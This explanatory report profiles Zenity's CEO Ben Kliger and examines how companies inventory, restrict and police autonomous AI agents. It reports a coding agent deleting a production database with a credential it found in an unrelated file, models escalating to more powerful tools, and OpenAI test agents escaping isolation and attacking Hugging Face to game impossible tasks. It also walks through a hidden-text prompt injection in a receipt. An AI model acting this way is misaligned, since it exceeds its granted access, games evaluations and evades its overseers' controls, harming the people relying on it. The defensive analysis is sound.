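# Ben Kliger on governing autonomous AI agents in companies

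## Who Ben Kliger is and how Zenity came to focus on AI agents

Ben Kliger is the Israeli chief executive of Zenity, which sells software for securing and governing AI agents inside large organisations. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps and take actions through other systems, with little human involvement. Kliger argues that companies are deploying agents faster than they are learning to control them. He believes a company must know which agents it runs, limit what they can reach, set rules for their behaviour and take responsibility for what they do.

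Kliger founded Zenity in 2021 with Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer. The company started with the small applications that office employees build for themselves, and moved to AI agents between late 2023 and 2025. Kliger offers that history as a reason to trust his judgement about agents.

### An expense bot and its vocabulary

In an example Zenity published in late 2023, someone in accounting wants a bot that keeps colleagues up to date on expenses. When asked how much money is left for office equipment this quarter, the bot queries a database, looks through reports and answers. The accountant cannot program but can build the bot in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a low-code platform. Such platforms let employees who are not programmers build applications and automations, typically by dragging components into place on a screen. The result is a copilot, an AI assistant that is built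 into workplace software and can read company data and sometimes act on it.

Suppose the accountant goes a step beyond Zenity's example and lets the bot open the receipts that employees send in, compare them with the travel policy and pay the claims. The bot is now an agent, because the model, rather than a person, works out the steps for each claim. Then suppose a receipt contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve everything from this sender and email the staff's bank details to an outside address. A language model processes its user's instructions and the contents of a document as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so the agent may follow the hidden instruction. Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

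The obvious defence is prompt filtering, which screens the text going into or out of a model for harmful or forbidden content. A filter will stop some poisoned receipts, but it judges wording, and many ordinary documents in an accounts department also politely ask for payment. In a 2026 post for Zenity, Kliger wrote that "prompt injection is not a solvable problem", and that companies get hurt when an agent connected to their email or financial systems takes an action it was not supposed to take.

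### Kliger before Zenity

Kliger gave the fullest account of his career in Globes' *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, a profile from May 2026. He served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, first as a systems operator and then, after about two years, in cybersecurity. He then spent about a year at the Prime Minister's Office. At the consulting firm Deloitte, he worked for two years on installing data security systems and on penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. In 2014 he became a product manager at Fortscale, a start-up that looked for threats in the behaviour of users and other entities on a network. Zenity's current product also looks for departures from expected behaviour, but in AI agents.

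Kliger then spent five and a half years at Microsoft, where he was a product manager in cloud security and later ran a group of product managers. Bargury worked in the same division. In a late 2024 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Zenity*, Kliger said the two of them saw employees all over Microsoft using business tools to make apps, automations and bots out of the IT department's sight. Many of these were poorly configured and had access to sensitive internal data, he said, and the company was struggling to secure them.

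### Applications that security teams could not see

Security teams could scan the code of ordinary software for known flaws, and a release process gave someone the chance to stop a bad version. An app that an employee assembles on a low-code platform has no source code of the usual kind to scan and no release process, and often nobody in security knows it exists.

Permissions make the problem worse. The expense bot needs a login to query the database. The accountant can make each user log in separately, or she can enter her own login, which the bot then uses for everyone. Zenity wrote that builders more often enter their own, partly because some connections work that way by default and partly because it is easiest. A colleague who isn't allowed to open the database can then get its contents by asking the bot. This can happen without an attacker, and the only AI involved is the part that phrases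 the answer.

Zenity set out to address this problem. It launched in April 2021 and came out of stealth that November with $5 million and a staff of 15, VentureBeat reported. Its product scanned the components of low-code applications for security policy violations, and the company also advertised that it could detect anomalous app behaviour and data leaving the organisation. In Calcalist's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round to secure* (2021), Kliger complained that customers were adopting low-code tools without realising the risks or "their part in the shared responsibility model", which divides security duties between the vendor that runs a platform and the customer that uses it.

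### From low-code to agents, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, when Zenity (2023) announced a $16.5 million Series A round led by Intel Capital, it still mentioned generative AI only in passing, as a complication for people who secure low-code platforms. Two months later, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft unveiled Copilot Studio, which let the employees whose apps Zenity was already scanning build AI assistants too. Zenity added support for the tool, claimed to be the first security vendor to do so, and called the work "a natural extension" of its business.

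On July 30, 2024, Zenity (2024) announced an investment led by M12, Microsoft's venture fund, along with plans for a joint sales effort. The following month, at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury showed how an outsider could take control of copilots such as Microsoft 365 Copilot without first compromising anyone's account.

That October, the word "agentic" reached the headline of Zenity's funding announcement. Zenity (2024) said its $38 million Series B round, co-led by Third Point Ventures and DTCP, was meant to "Secure Agentic AI". The product was slower to change than the headline, and Calcalist's *Zenity raises $38 million Series B to protect AI copilots* described a platform for copilots and low-code applications.

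The wording of one of the company's statistics changed along with the headline. In July Zenity reported that its researchers had found more than 79,000 "applications" per organisation, over 60% of them with serious vulnerabilities. In October the figure was nearly 80,000 "AI agents, apps, and automations" per large enterprise, over 62% of them with some type of vulnerability. The numbers are so close that they probably come from the same research. If so, some of July's applications were relabelled as agents by October, and the total doesn't show how many could choose their own actions.

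Kliger dated the change to that year. In a year-end letter for Zenity, he called the expansion to AI agents "a bold step forward". In May 2025 he had three minutes on stage at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and a Microsoft vice president responsible for Copilot Studio endorsed the product in the accompanying release by Zenity (2025). The market he was addressing had grown large. Microsoft (2025) reported that more than 230,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio to build agents and automations, though that figure, too, combines agents with simpler tools.

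The $125 million Series C round followed on August 3, 2026, led by Norwest. By then Kliger was contrasting Zenity with the rest of the field. "We've seen several waves of AI security", he told Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round to police AI*, "starting with models and securing prompts". Zenity focuses on the agent and checks its actions while it works. He pointed to a case from that summer in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called it "an industry-defining moment". The models did cause harm through their actions, but the case began in a laboratory's security test and is only indirect evidence about office agents.

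Zenity's business figures come from the company itself. Kliger told Calcalist that annual revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars and had tripled in each of the past two years (*Zenity raises $125 million Series C as AI agent security startup accelerates*). He declined to tell Gordon whether the company was profitable.

Four months after that round, on December 3, 2026, the network and security company F5 announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, gave a reason close to Kliger's argument: "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). The Israeli newspaper Globes reported a higher price of $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock in *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026). Additional equity for retaining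 employees, mentioned in EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), may explain part of the gap. F5 plans to complete the purchase by April 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*).

Kliger therefore has a large commercial interest in how companies see the risks of agents. Zenity sells more when agents look dangerous and existing controls look inadequate. Globes reported that he and Bargury each hold 10% of the company and will each receive about $100 million in cash from the sale. Microsoft also has mixed interests, since it is an investor in Zenity through M12 and a sales partner, and it makes Copilot Studio, whose risks Zenity offers to manage. These interests do not make Kliger wrong, but his statements about the size of the problem need support from people who do not sell a solution to it.

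### Was it a pivot?

An interviewer for M12's *Founders Feature* (July 2025) asked Kliger about a significant pivot or change in strategy. He answered that the move to agents "was not a pivot, but a natural progression of our original mission", because everything Zenity did for low-code "applies directly towards securing AI Agents". We can first check this claim against how the company described itself over five years.

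| Date | Zenity's description of itself or its work | Where |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | "governance and security solution for low-code/no-code applications" | statement to VentureBeat |
| September 2023 | "world's first platform for securing low-code/no-code development" | Zenity, Series A release |
| July 2024 | "a leader in securing enterprise copilots and low-code development" | Zenity, M12 release |
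| October 2024 | "the leader in securing agentic AI" at the top; "enterprise Copilots and Low-Code development" at the foot | Zenity, Series B release |
| May 2025 | "end-to-end security and governance platform for AI Agents" | Zenity, Copilot Studio release |
| 2026 | "Securing AI Agents Everywhere" | Kliger's post for Zenity |

In under two years, Zenity's description went from being entirely about low-code to not mentioning it. That looks like a pivot in marketing, but Kliger has a good case that the work itself changed less.

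Copilot Studio is itself a low-code tool, so the first agents Zenity covered were built by employees it was already watching, on a family of platforms it already knew. The agents were as hidden as the earlier low-code apps and had largely the same flaws. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that Zenity's largest deployment was at a technology company with upwards of a million agents, apps, copilots, bots and automations. The company identified 90,000 vulnerabilities and mitigated 80,000 of them within three months. Kliger attributed them to misconfigurations, risky default settings that nobody had changed, and guest users with privileged access to internal data, all of which can also occur in an expense app with no AI. The figures are Kliger's own, but he had no obvious reason to make the faults sound so ordinary.

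Low-code did not prepare Zenity for software that chooses its own actions. The builder of a conventional low-code app fixes its steps in advance, so a scan of its parts shows fairly well what it will do. A scan of an agent shows only what it can do, because its next action depends on the model and whatever text it has just read. The agent that pays the poisoned receipt may be using exactly the permissions its owner meant it to have, in which case a permissions check would find nothing wrong. Somebody has to judge whether the payment fits the agent's purpose before the money leaves. Bargury made a similar distinction in a 2025 conversation with Cloud Wars, between new risks from agents that behave unpredictably and traditional risks that the pace of AI has enlarged.

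Kliger had said much the same a few weeks before the M12 interview. Writing for Zenity after Build, he called agents "a new attack surface" that "requires a new approach", and said traditional tools "were built for users, apps, or infrastructure". Zenity's 2021 product was a tool for apps. Either some of that low-code work does not apply directly to agents, or the new approach is less new than he told his readers. Zenity did say its 2021 product could spot anomalous behaviour, which reduces the conflict a little. Still, "natural progression" fits the part of the business that finds agents and checks their permissions much better than the part that judges their actions.

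His account of the founding has also shifted. He told M12 that Zenity began with business users' applications and workflows and adapted as AI arrived, which agrees with the coverage from 2021. When he announced Zenity's Series C round in August 2026, he wrote that he and Bargury had believed from the start that AI would let millions of people build software, and that they would be protecting "systems that think, decide, and act on their own". Nothing VentureBeat or Calcalist reported at the launch concerns AI. Kliger may have held the belief privately, and his 2026 claim to have bet on agents "three years ago" fits the Copilot Studio work of late 2023. But the documented head start is several years of finding badly configured office applications. That experience gives him more authority on hidden agents and loose permissions than on stopping an agent mid-task.

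## Finding a company's agents and limiting what they can reach

After appearing at Microsoft Build in May 2025, Kliger wrote on Zenity's blog that most organisations "have no idea how many AI Agents they're running", what those agents do or what data they touch. He gave no figures. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, and 75% said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent or had already deployed one. But a company can deploy agents and still keep track of them, so Kliger's claim needs separate evidence.

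Kliger's remedy begins with listing the company's agents, which he calls observability. The next step is to manage what each agent can reach. This is posture management, which means checking configurations and permissions against policy and correcting them before they cause harm. Kliger gives each step about a sentence, and most of the practical detail comes from product material such as Zenity's *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform*.

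### How a company builds an inventory

An agent inventory is a current record of every agent in a company, with its owner, tools, permissions and data. The security team first connects the inventory software to each platform where employees build agents, such as Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce or Amazon's Bedrock. The software then requests a list of agents from each platform. Kliger presents this as easy because the platforms already have interfaces for such requests. Agents that run on employees' own machines need another method, and Zenity sells monitoring software for those devices.

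The company then creates a record for each agent. For the accountant's expense agent, which reads receipts and pays claims, the record would list her as the owner and include the database, the payment system and email among its tools. It would also show that the agent handles bank details, that anyone in the company can message it, and that it runs on her own login.

The software compares the list with the agents the company has approved and flags the rest. A flagged agent may be harmless, since employees often build one to save time and don't think to ask for approval. Someone in security still has to find the owner and approve, restrict or shut down the agent. The company has to repeat this process because the accountant can add a tool in an afternoon, or leave the company while the agent keeps running. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 21% of respondents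 had a formal process for retiring agents.

The list covers only agents that the connections can reach. As the alliance points out in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, an agent can arrive as a plugin, a feature that someone switches on in existing software, or a quick internal script. A script has no platform that the software can query. In the alliance's survey, scripting and internal automation were the most common places for unknown agents to turn up (51%). An agent on a personal laptop, or in an employee's private account with an outside service, may never appear on the list.

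Hara, who has run security at institutions including Wells Fargo and Bank of America, told a panel that a company securing only 80% of its agents should not "even bother" (Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise starts with identity*). That is roughly right for an attacker who can search for the weakest agent, but too harsh about accidents. Even with an incomplete list of its agents, a company can fix some of the over-powerful ones, and each one it fixes is one fewer that can delete something by mistake.

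### Whose access the agent uses

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Computer scientists have applied it since the 1970s. Zenity's product material uses the term. In his Build post, Kliger wrote about keeping agents out of systems they shouldn't be accessing, without using the term. The rule limits the damage from attacks like Bargury's hijacking of copilots at Black Hat in 2024, because an attacker who takes over an agent gets whatever that agent can reach.

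*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares two ways an agent can get access. A user can delegate her own access to the agent, or the company can give it a separate identity. Delegation is quicker, but it gives the agent everything the user can reach. An agent using an accountant's login may be able to change suppliers' bank details and open salary files. A person mostly ignores access she doesn't need, but an agent may use it after reading a receipt that contains malicious instructions. With a separate identity, the company can limit the agent to the expense database and later withdraw that access without locking the accountant out.

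Posture management turns this into a routine check. The security team writes a rule, for example that no agent open to all staff may run on its builder's login. The software compares the rule with the inventory, and the expense agent fails. Kliger told Pulse 2.0 that Zenity can also make repairs silently, without waiting for the agent's builder. Another check compares the permissions an agent holds with those it has used. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Unused permissions are obvious candidates for removal, although an agent that closes the books every December may still need permissions that look unnecessary in June.

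None of this can show whether a permitted action is sensible. Zenity concedes this in a SecuritySenses post, "Least Privilege Isn't Enough for AI Agents", and sells separate controls to block actions as they happen.

### Why the right limit is hard to find

Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, the access it needs changes with each request. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. This extra access is dangerous because a malicious instruction in a public repository has reportedly led an agent to copy its user's private repositories to where anyone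 could see them. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository.

Even a tool that an agent needs can give it more access than its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits at several levels, including the details of each request and the amount of data returned. The expense agent may need the payment tool but have no reason to send $40,000 or to pay anyone who is not an employee. It may need one person's balance but not the whole table. According to the paper, researchers have no agreed way to judge such limits. A useful test would count the attacks they stop, the legitimate requests they refuse and the trouble they cause users.

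It would help if agents used the least powerful tool that does the job, but they often don't. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was sufficient. Many chose the more powerful one, and did so more often after a tool had temporarily failed. Parkinson and colleagues report, probably from the same benchmark, that 6 of 11 models made the unnecessary choice more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after failures. Additional training worked much better, but a company that rents its model usually can't retrain it.

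Kliger gave his own example of harm, involving a procurement agent, in an interview that Zenity republished. He said a vague prompt had set off a chain of requests to other systems and leaked sensitive supplier data, and that nobody had "scoped or governed" how the agent could behave. He did not name the company or give a date, so outsiders cannot check the story. The PocketOS case is easier to check because both the customer and its hosting provider published accounts.

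### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held the live data its customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He had been using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

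The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the hosting provider, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one command, which deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

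When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what happened inside it. But the model met an obstacle and then used a more powerful credential, which resembles the escalation in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*.

Railway's system would have refused the command, whatever the model had worked out, if the token had lacked the authority to delete a production volume. Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a token without that authority. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens did exist, including ones for a single project and environment,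 and that Crane's had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But this token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, it had to have some access to production. In that case, Crane would have needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions permissions this narrow only for outside apps that connect on a user's behalf, so Crane's complaint seems fair on this point.

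The agent's ability to read the file also mattered. Nobody had given it the token, so an inventory of the access people had granted it would have shown no problem that morning. Parkinson and colleagues use a better measure, which counts everything an agent can cause to happen, including through any credential it can reach. By that measure, the coding agent controlled production as soon as it could open the file.

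Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its system so that volumes deleted by command stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. That delay would have made the mistake easy to undo, even with the same token in the same file.

### How common the problem is

The technology company that fixed 80,000 of its 90,000 vulnerabilities was Zenity's largest deployment, a Fortune 100 customer that Kliger doesn't name. If his figures are right, they are decent evidence that a big company can find and fix such faults quickly. They show little about agents, because the million or so items included apps and other automations, and Kliger gave no breakdown. The figures also fit poorly with the vulnerability rate of over 62% that Zenity reported the same year. Even if each of the 90,000 vulnerabilities had been in a different item, only about 9% of the million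 items would have had one. The two counts may define a vulnerability differently.

Zenity paid the Cloud Security Alliance to run a survey and helped write the questions. The alliance collected 445 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, and its analysts interpreted the answers. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reported that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the past year, 47% had had a security incident involving an agent, and 58% needed at least five hours to detect and respond to one.

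The main finding was that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organisations, and never at 8%. Kliger put this more strongly in the press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), calling such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", including people whose agents rarely exceed their permissions and perhaps people who don't know. The alliance also defines a violation broadly. Its example in *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) is an agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one for a quote. This is worth knowing about, but it is much less serious than deleting a database.

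Other surveys allow some comparison. The alliance ran the survey on unknown agents for Token Security, another vendor. SecurityBrief UK covered a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence Security. The identity company Okta published its own survey, *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, published another (2026).

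| Survey | Vendor behind it | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% highly confident they could see their agents; 82% had found unknown ones in the past year |
| Enterprise Management Associates | Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | 94% confident their agents had no excess access; 33% enforced least privilege |
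| Okta | Okta | 306 security executives | 47% confident they could identify all their agents |
| ISACA | none named | more than 3,400 professionals | 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident |

The vendors' results all support Kliger's view, and all these vendors sell a remedy. A survey for AvePoint, which also sells AI governance software, produced a lower figure. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. ISACA's poll is the largest and most independent, though ISACA sells training in AI security. The poll asked about AI systems in general, so it supports the idea that companies have weak control over their AI but doesn't show whether they can list their agents.

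Government agencies have less to gain, and in May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued joint guidance that listed privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks of agents (CISA, 2026). So the problem is real and probably widespread. The surveys justify saying that many companies have agents they did not know about and agents without a clear owner, but Kliger's claim that most have "no idea" how many they run goes further.

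### Do tight limits make agents useless?

An agent saves little work if it has to stop for approval before every important step. CyberArk's *Illusion of control* says this removes most of the agent's business value, even though CyberArk sells access controls. The approvals may also provide little protection. Gautam, the security chief of the delivery company Instacart, has seen users repeatedly approve requests without reading them, until they tell the agent to stop asking (Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*). One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to Parkinson and colleagues. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine.

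Gautam proposes settling more of the limits beforehand. His team looks at what data an agent is meant to use and the minimum it needs. Immler, who spoke on the same panel as Hara, wants agents to request access at the moment they need it, as administrators of sensitive systems often do. Gartner (2026) warns against giving every agent the same limits and predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures. Bans also cause problems, because employees who can't use approved tools tend to find unapproved ones, and those agents won't be in the inventory. Kliger agrees that security teams should not block adoption, but he has published nothing that measures how much useful work strict limits prevent.

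Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course in which an agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time. Each loan draws on a budget that refills, and stronger powers use more of it. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The weight is then multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share the agent already has of three things it must never have together in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send information out. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of them and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. Returning access does not lower the multiplier, because what the agent read may still be in its context. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well this works.

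The rule is hard to apply to the expense agent, which has to read receipts from outside, handle bank details and make payments, the combination the rule forbids. The company could have a person approve each payment, but it would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Or it could let the payment system look up the bank details, so that the agent never sees them and can't leak them. The agent could then work without supervision, but it could still pay a false claim.

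## Setting rules for agents and enforcing them while they work

Limits on access would not stop the expense agent from paying a false claim. For such problems, Kliger wants companies to write rules for agents' behaviour and have software check each action against them. He said this in an interview with the website Safety Detectives, which Zenity republished without a date. He called prompt filtering "necessary, but nowhere near enough", because he sees the danger in how an agent reasons and which tools it chains together.

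### What prompt filters can stop

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen filters on the kind of text an agent's tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and database records. At a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, one filter, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the hidden instructions in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. At its normal setting, it treated the message "Password updated." as an attack.

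Across the fifteen filters, false alarm rates at normal settings ranged from zero to over 90%. An agent reads several texts during a task, so false alarms add up. A filter called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless texts in one benchmark, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks.

These results support Kliger's view that filters are "nowhere near enough", but his comparison of them to a speed bump in front of a runaway train is too harsh on the best ones. A filter from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks in two agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms, but only 37.7% in a third. Liu used fixed attacks, so someone who studied the filter could probably get more past it. Even so, it catches enough attacks that a company would be foolish to switch it off.

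Kliger's argument is stronger when there is no malicious text to find. In his procurement example, the trouble started with a vague user request, which contains nothing for a filter to flag. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an academic survey, recommends checking the model's output as well as its input, because it found that output checks can stop harmful actions whose prompts looked harmless.

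### From a written policy to a working rule

Kliger advises companies to compare notes with each other and to add telemetry, the automatic recording of what a system does. For an agent, this means recording which tools it used, what it sent to them, what they returned and who made the request. Without such records, the procurement company would have struggled to work out how its data got out.

Kliger also wants a record of the agent's decisions, so that security staff can ask "Why did the agent do that?" This record is harder to get than the list of actions, and it is weaker evidence. An agent can give a reason for every step, but the reason may be no more reliable than the explanation the coding agent gave after deleting PocketOS's database.

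Policy-as-code means writing rules of conduct so that software can check and enforce them. Software cannot check a handbook instruction such as "treat supplier data with care", so someone has to turn it into specific conditions. For example, if the procurement agent uses the email tool to write to an address outside the company, the software blocks the message. According to Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*, the company's product includes an AI assistant that drafts such rules from a plain-language request, and it flags rules that contradict each other. A person still has to read the draft, because the software will enforce any mistakes in it.

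Kliger then tells companies to test whole workflows instead of single prompts. In the procurement case, every request in the chain may have looked ordinary. A useful test would be to give the agent a vague task and follow everything it does, up to the last message it sends.

Finally, he recommends working with business teams early. He mostly presents this as a way to build goodwill, since nobody invites a security team that always says no. It also has a more practical benefit, because business teams know what their agents need to do. The purchasing department, for example, knows whether its agent is supposed to email suppliers, while a security team that has to guess will write a rule that either leaves a security gap or blocks legitimate work.

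### How software checks an action

Runtime enforcement means checking an agent's action while the agent works, and allowing, changing or blocking the action. Microsoft describes the process for Copilot Studio in preview documentation. Suppose the expense agent has read a receipt and decided to pay the sender $900.

1. The agent proposes the payment. It selects the payment tool, fills in the amount and recipient, and gives a reason.
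2. Before the payment runs, Copilot Studio sends the proposal to an outside security system. It includes the recent conversation, the results of earlier steps, and the identities of the agent and the user.
3. The security system compares the payment with the company's rules and, if the product supports it, with the agent's stated purpose.
4. The system replies "allow" or "block". If it blocks the payment, the agent stops and the user gets a notice.
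5. Copilot Studio logs the exchange, so that administrators can later see what the agent attempted and how well the security system performed.

Zenity's product for Copilot Studio appears to work this way, since Zenity sends customers to Microsoft's guide to set it up. Zenity also advertises that it can modify an action, for example by removing sensitive data, but Microsoft's documentation for this connection mentions only allowing and blocking.

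If the security system doesn't reply within one second, Copilot Studio lets the action go ahead by default. Administrators can choose to block it instead, but then a slow or broken security service would stop every agent in that environment. The default fits poorly with Kliger's own standard. "Detection after exfiltration is not security", he wrote in a 2026 post for Zenity, where exfiltration means getting data out of the company. Blocking is surely the better choice for an agent that pays people, though the setting hardly matters for one that looks up the canteen menu.

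The check also creates a privacy risk. Microsoft warns that customers cannot choose which data the security system receives, and that an outside provider may store that data in another region.

A badly written new rule can stop useful work across the company. Wise, in *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, a product article for Zenity, advises customers to run each new rule first in a detection-only mode, in which the software only records what it would have blocked. This is sensible, though a real attack during the trial would go through. Once the rule is active, Zenity's software can block a single action or quarantine the whole agent. Wise recommends sending severe or ambiguous cases to a person.

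### Three possible rules for the procurement agent

Kliger did not say where the unnamed procurement company's data went, so outsiders cannot tell which rule would have prevented the leak. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent emailed one supplier's prices to a competing supplier.

The simplest rule is that the procurement agent may never email anyone outside the company. This would have stopped the leak, whatever the agent's reasoning. But it would not stop the agent from putting the prices in a shared document that outsiders can open, or from sending them to a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. It would also prevent the agent from asking suppliers for quotes, which may be a large part of its job.

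A more careful rule would bar the agent from writing to a different supplier in the same session once it has opened one supplier's prices. The agent can still ask for quotes. To apply the rule, the software has to keep a record of earlier steps, and Wise reports that about a third of Zenity's ready-made rules cover sequences of this kind. But the rule no longer applies if the agent saves the prices in a note and reads the note the next day. The rule would also block an innocent question to one supplier about a late delivery if the agent had just looked up another supplier's prices.

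The company could instead require every action to serve the buyer's request. That rule covers the shared document and the note without anyone anticipating them. But the software would have to infer what the buyer wanted, and in Kliger's example the request was vague. If the buyer had written "get us the best deal on laptops", showing one supplier another's price could look like negotiation. A check on intent is therefore weak in the kind of case Kliger used to argue for governing behaviour.

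In practice a company would combine these rules. Most of Wise's customer examples use the simple kind. A financial firm blocks any agent message that mentions a confidential project by name, and an asset manager blocks its agents from contacting certain outside domains. The financial firm's rule would miss a message that described the project without naming it.

### Fixed rules and judgements about intent

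Bargury calls fixed rules "hard boundaries", and told Enterprise Security Tech that securing AI also requires understanding an agent's intent and context. Zenity (2026) combined the two ideas in its Series C announcement, claiming that its product "deterministically" allows, modifies or blocks actions by understanding intent. A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a reading of intent can be wrong, and a rule that acts on a wrong reading will be wrong every time.

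Fixed rules can be very reliable at what they cover. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used customer-service tasks, among others, to test rules that a computer proof checker had verified. No rule-breaking action got through, because the system is designed to carry out only actions that the rules allow. Two other guards made no statistically significant difference to the violation rate, which was 2.0% without a guard, 1.6% with one and 2.6% with the other. Most of the violations they missed involved doing things in the wrong order, such as making a change to a customer's phone line before identifying the customer.

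A perfect score of this kind does not cover harm that nobody wrote a rule against, or show that legitimate work gets through. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Judging each action in context has its own typical errors. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a guard to do this and examined all 575 of its mistakes on a set of benchmarks. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. This is a problem for the expense agent, which uses a sensitive tool all day. Many of the 268 misses required the guard to connect intent, authority and consequences across several steps, as it would have to do in the procurement case.

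In the most encouraging result, from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard that checked actions during execution did better than instructions in the agent's system prompt. The guard corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Most of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a necessary step, so the result is better evidence about reliability than about attacks.

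Even a 0.5% false alarm rate is a lot for a large company. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the guard stops eight of those. If the same rate applied to each action, the guard would also stop about 500 legitimate actions, so 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. Staff who see that many false alarms may start approving everything.

Kliger is more optimistic. In his 2026 post, he described a scenario in which Zenity's software blocks an attack while the agent continues its legitimate work, but he gave no measurements.

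### The break-in at Hugging Face

Kliger told Gordon that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was "industry-defining" because it showed the need to secure agents' actions and autonomy, not just what people type into them. The most detailed independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models, appeared about three weeks later. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but gave METR free use of its models.

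OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

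This supports Kliger's concern with actions. In METR's account, no outsider planted an instruction, so a filter looking for one would have missed how the attack began. Like Kliger, one of the investigators takes the attack seriously, calling it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity.

The case is a much weaker argument for the controls Kliger sells. Those controls let a company govern its own agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could have checked their actions, and they got around the barrier it already had. Nobody has shown that another layer would have stopped them. A check on whether the agents' actions fit their purpose would have had particular trouble, because their assigned job was to break into software and an attack would have looked much like that work.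 A fixed rule against contacting outside systems would have suited the case better, but the sealed test environment was already supposed to prevent such contact.

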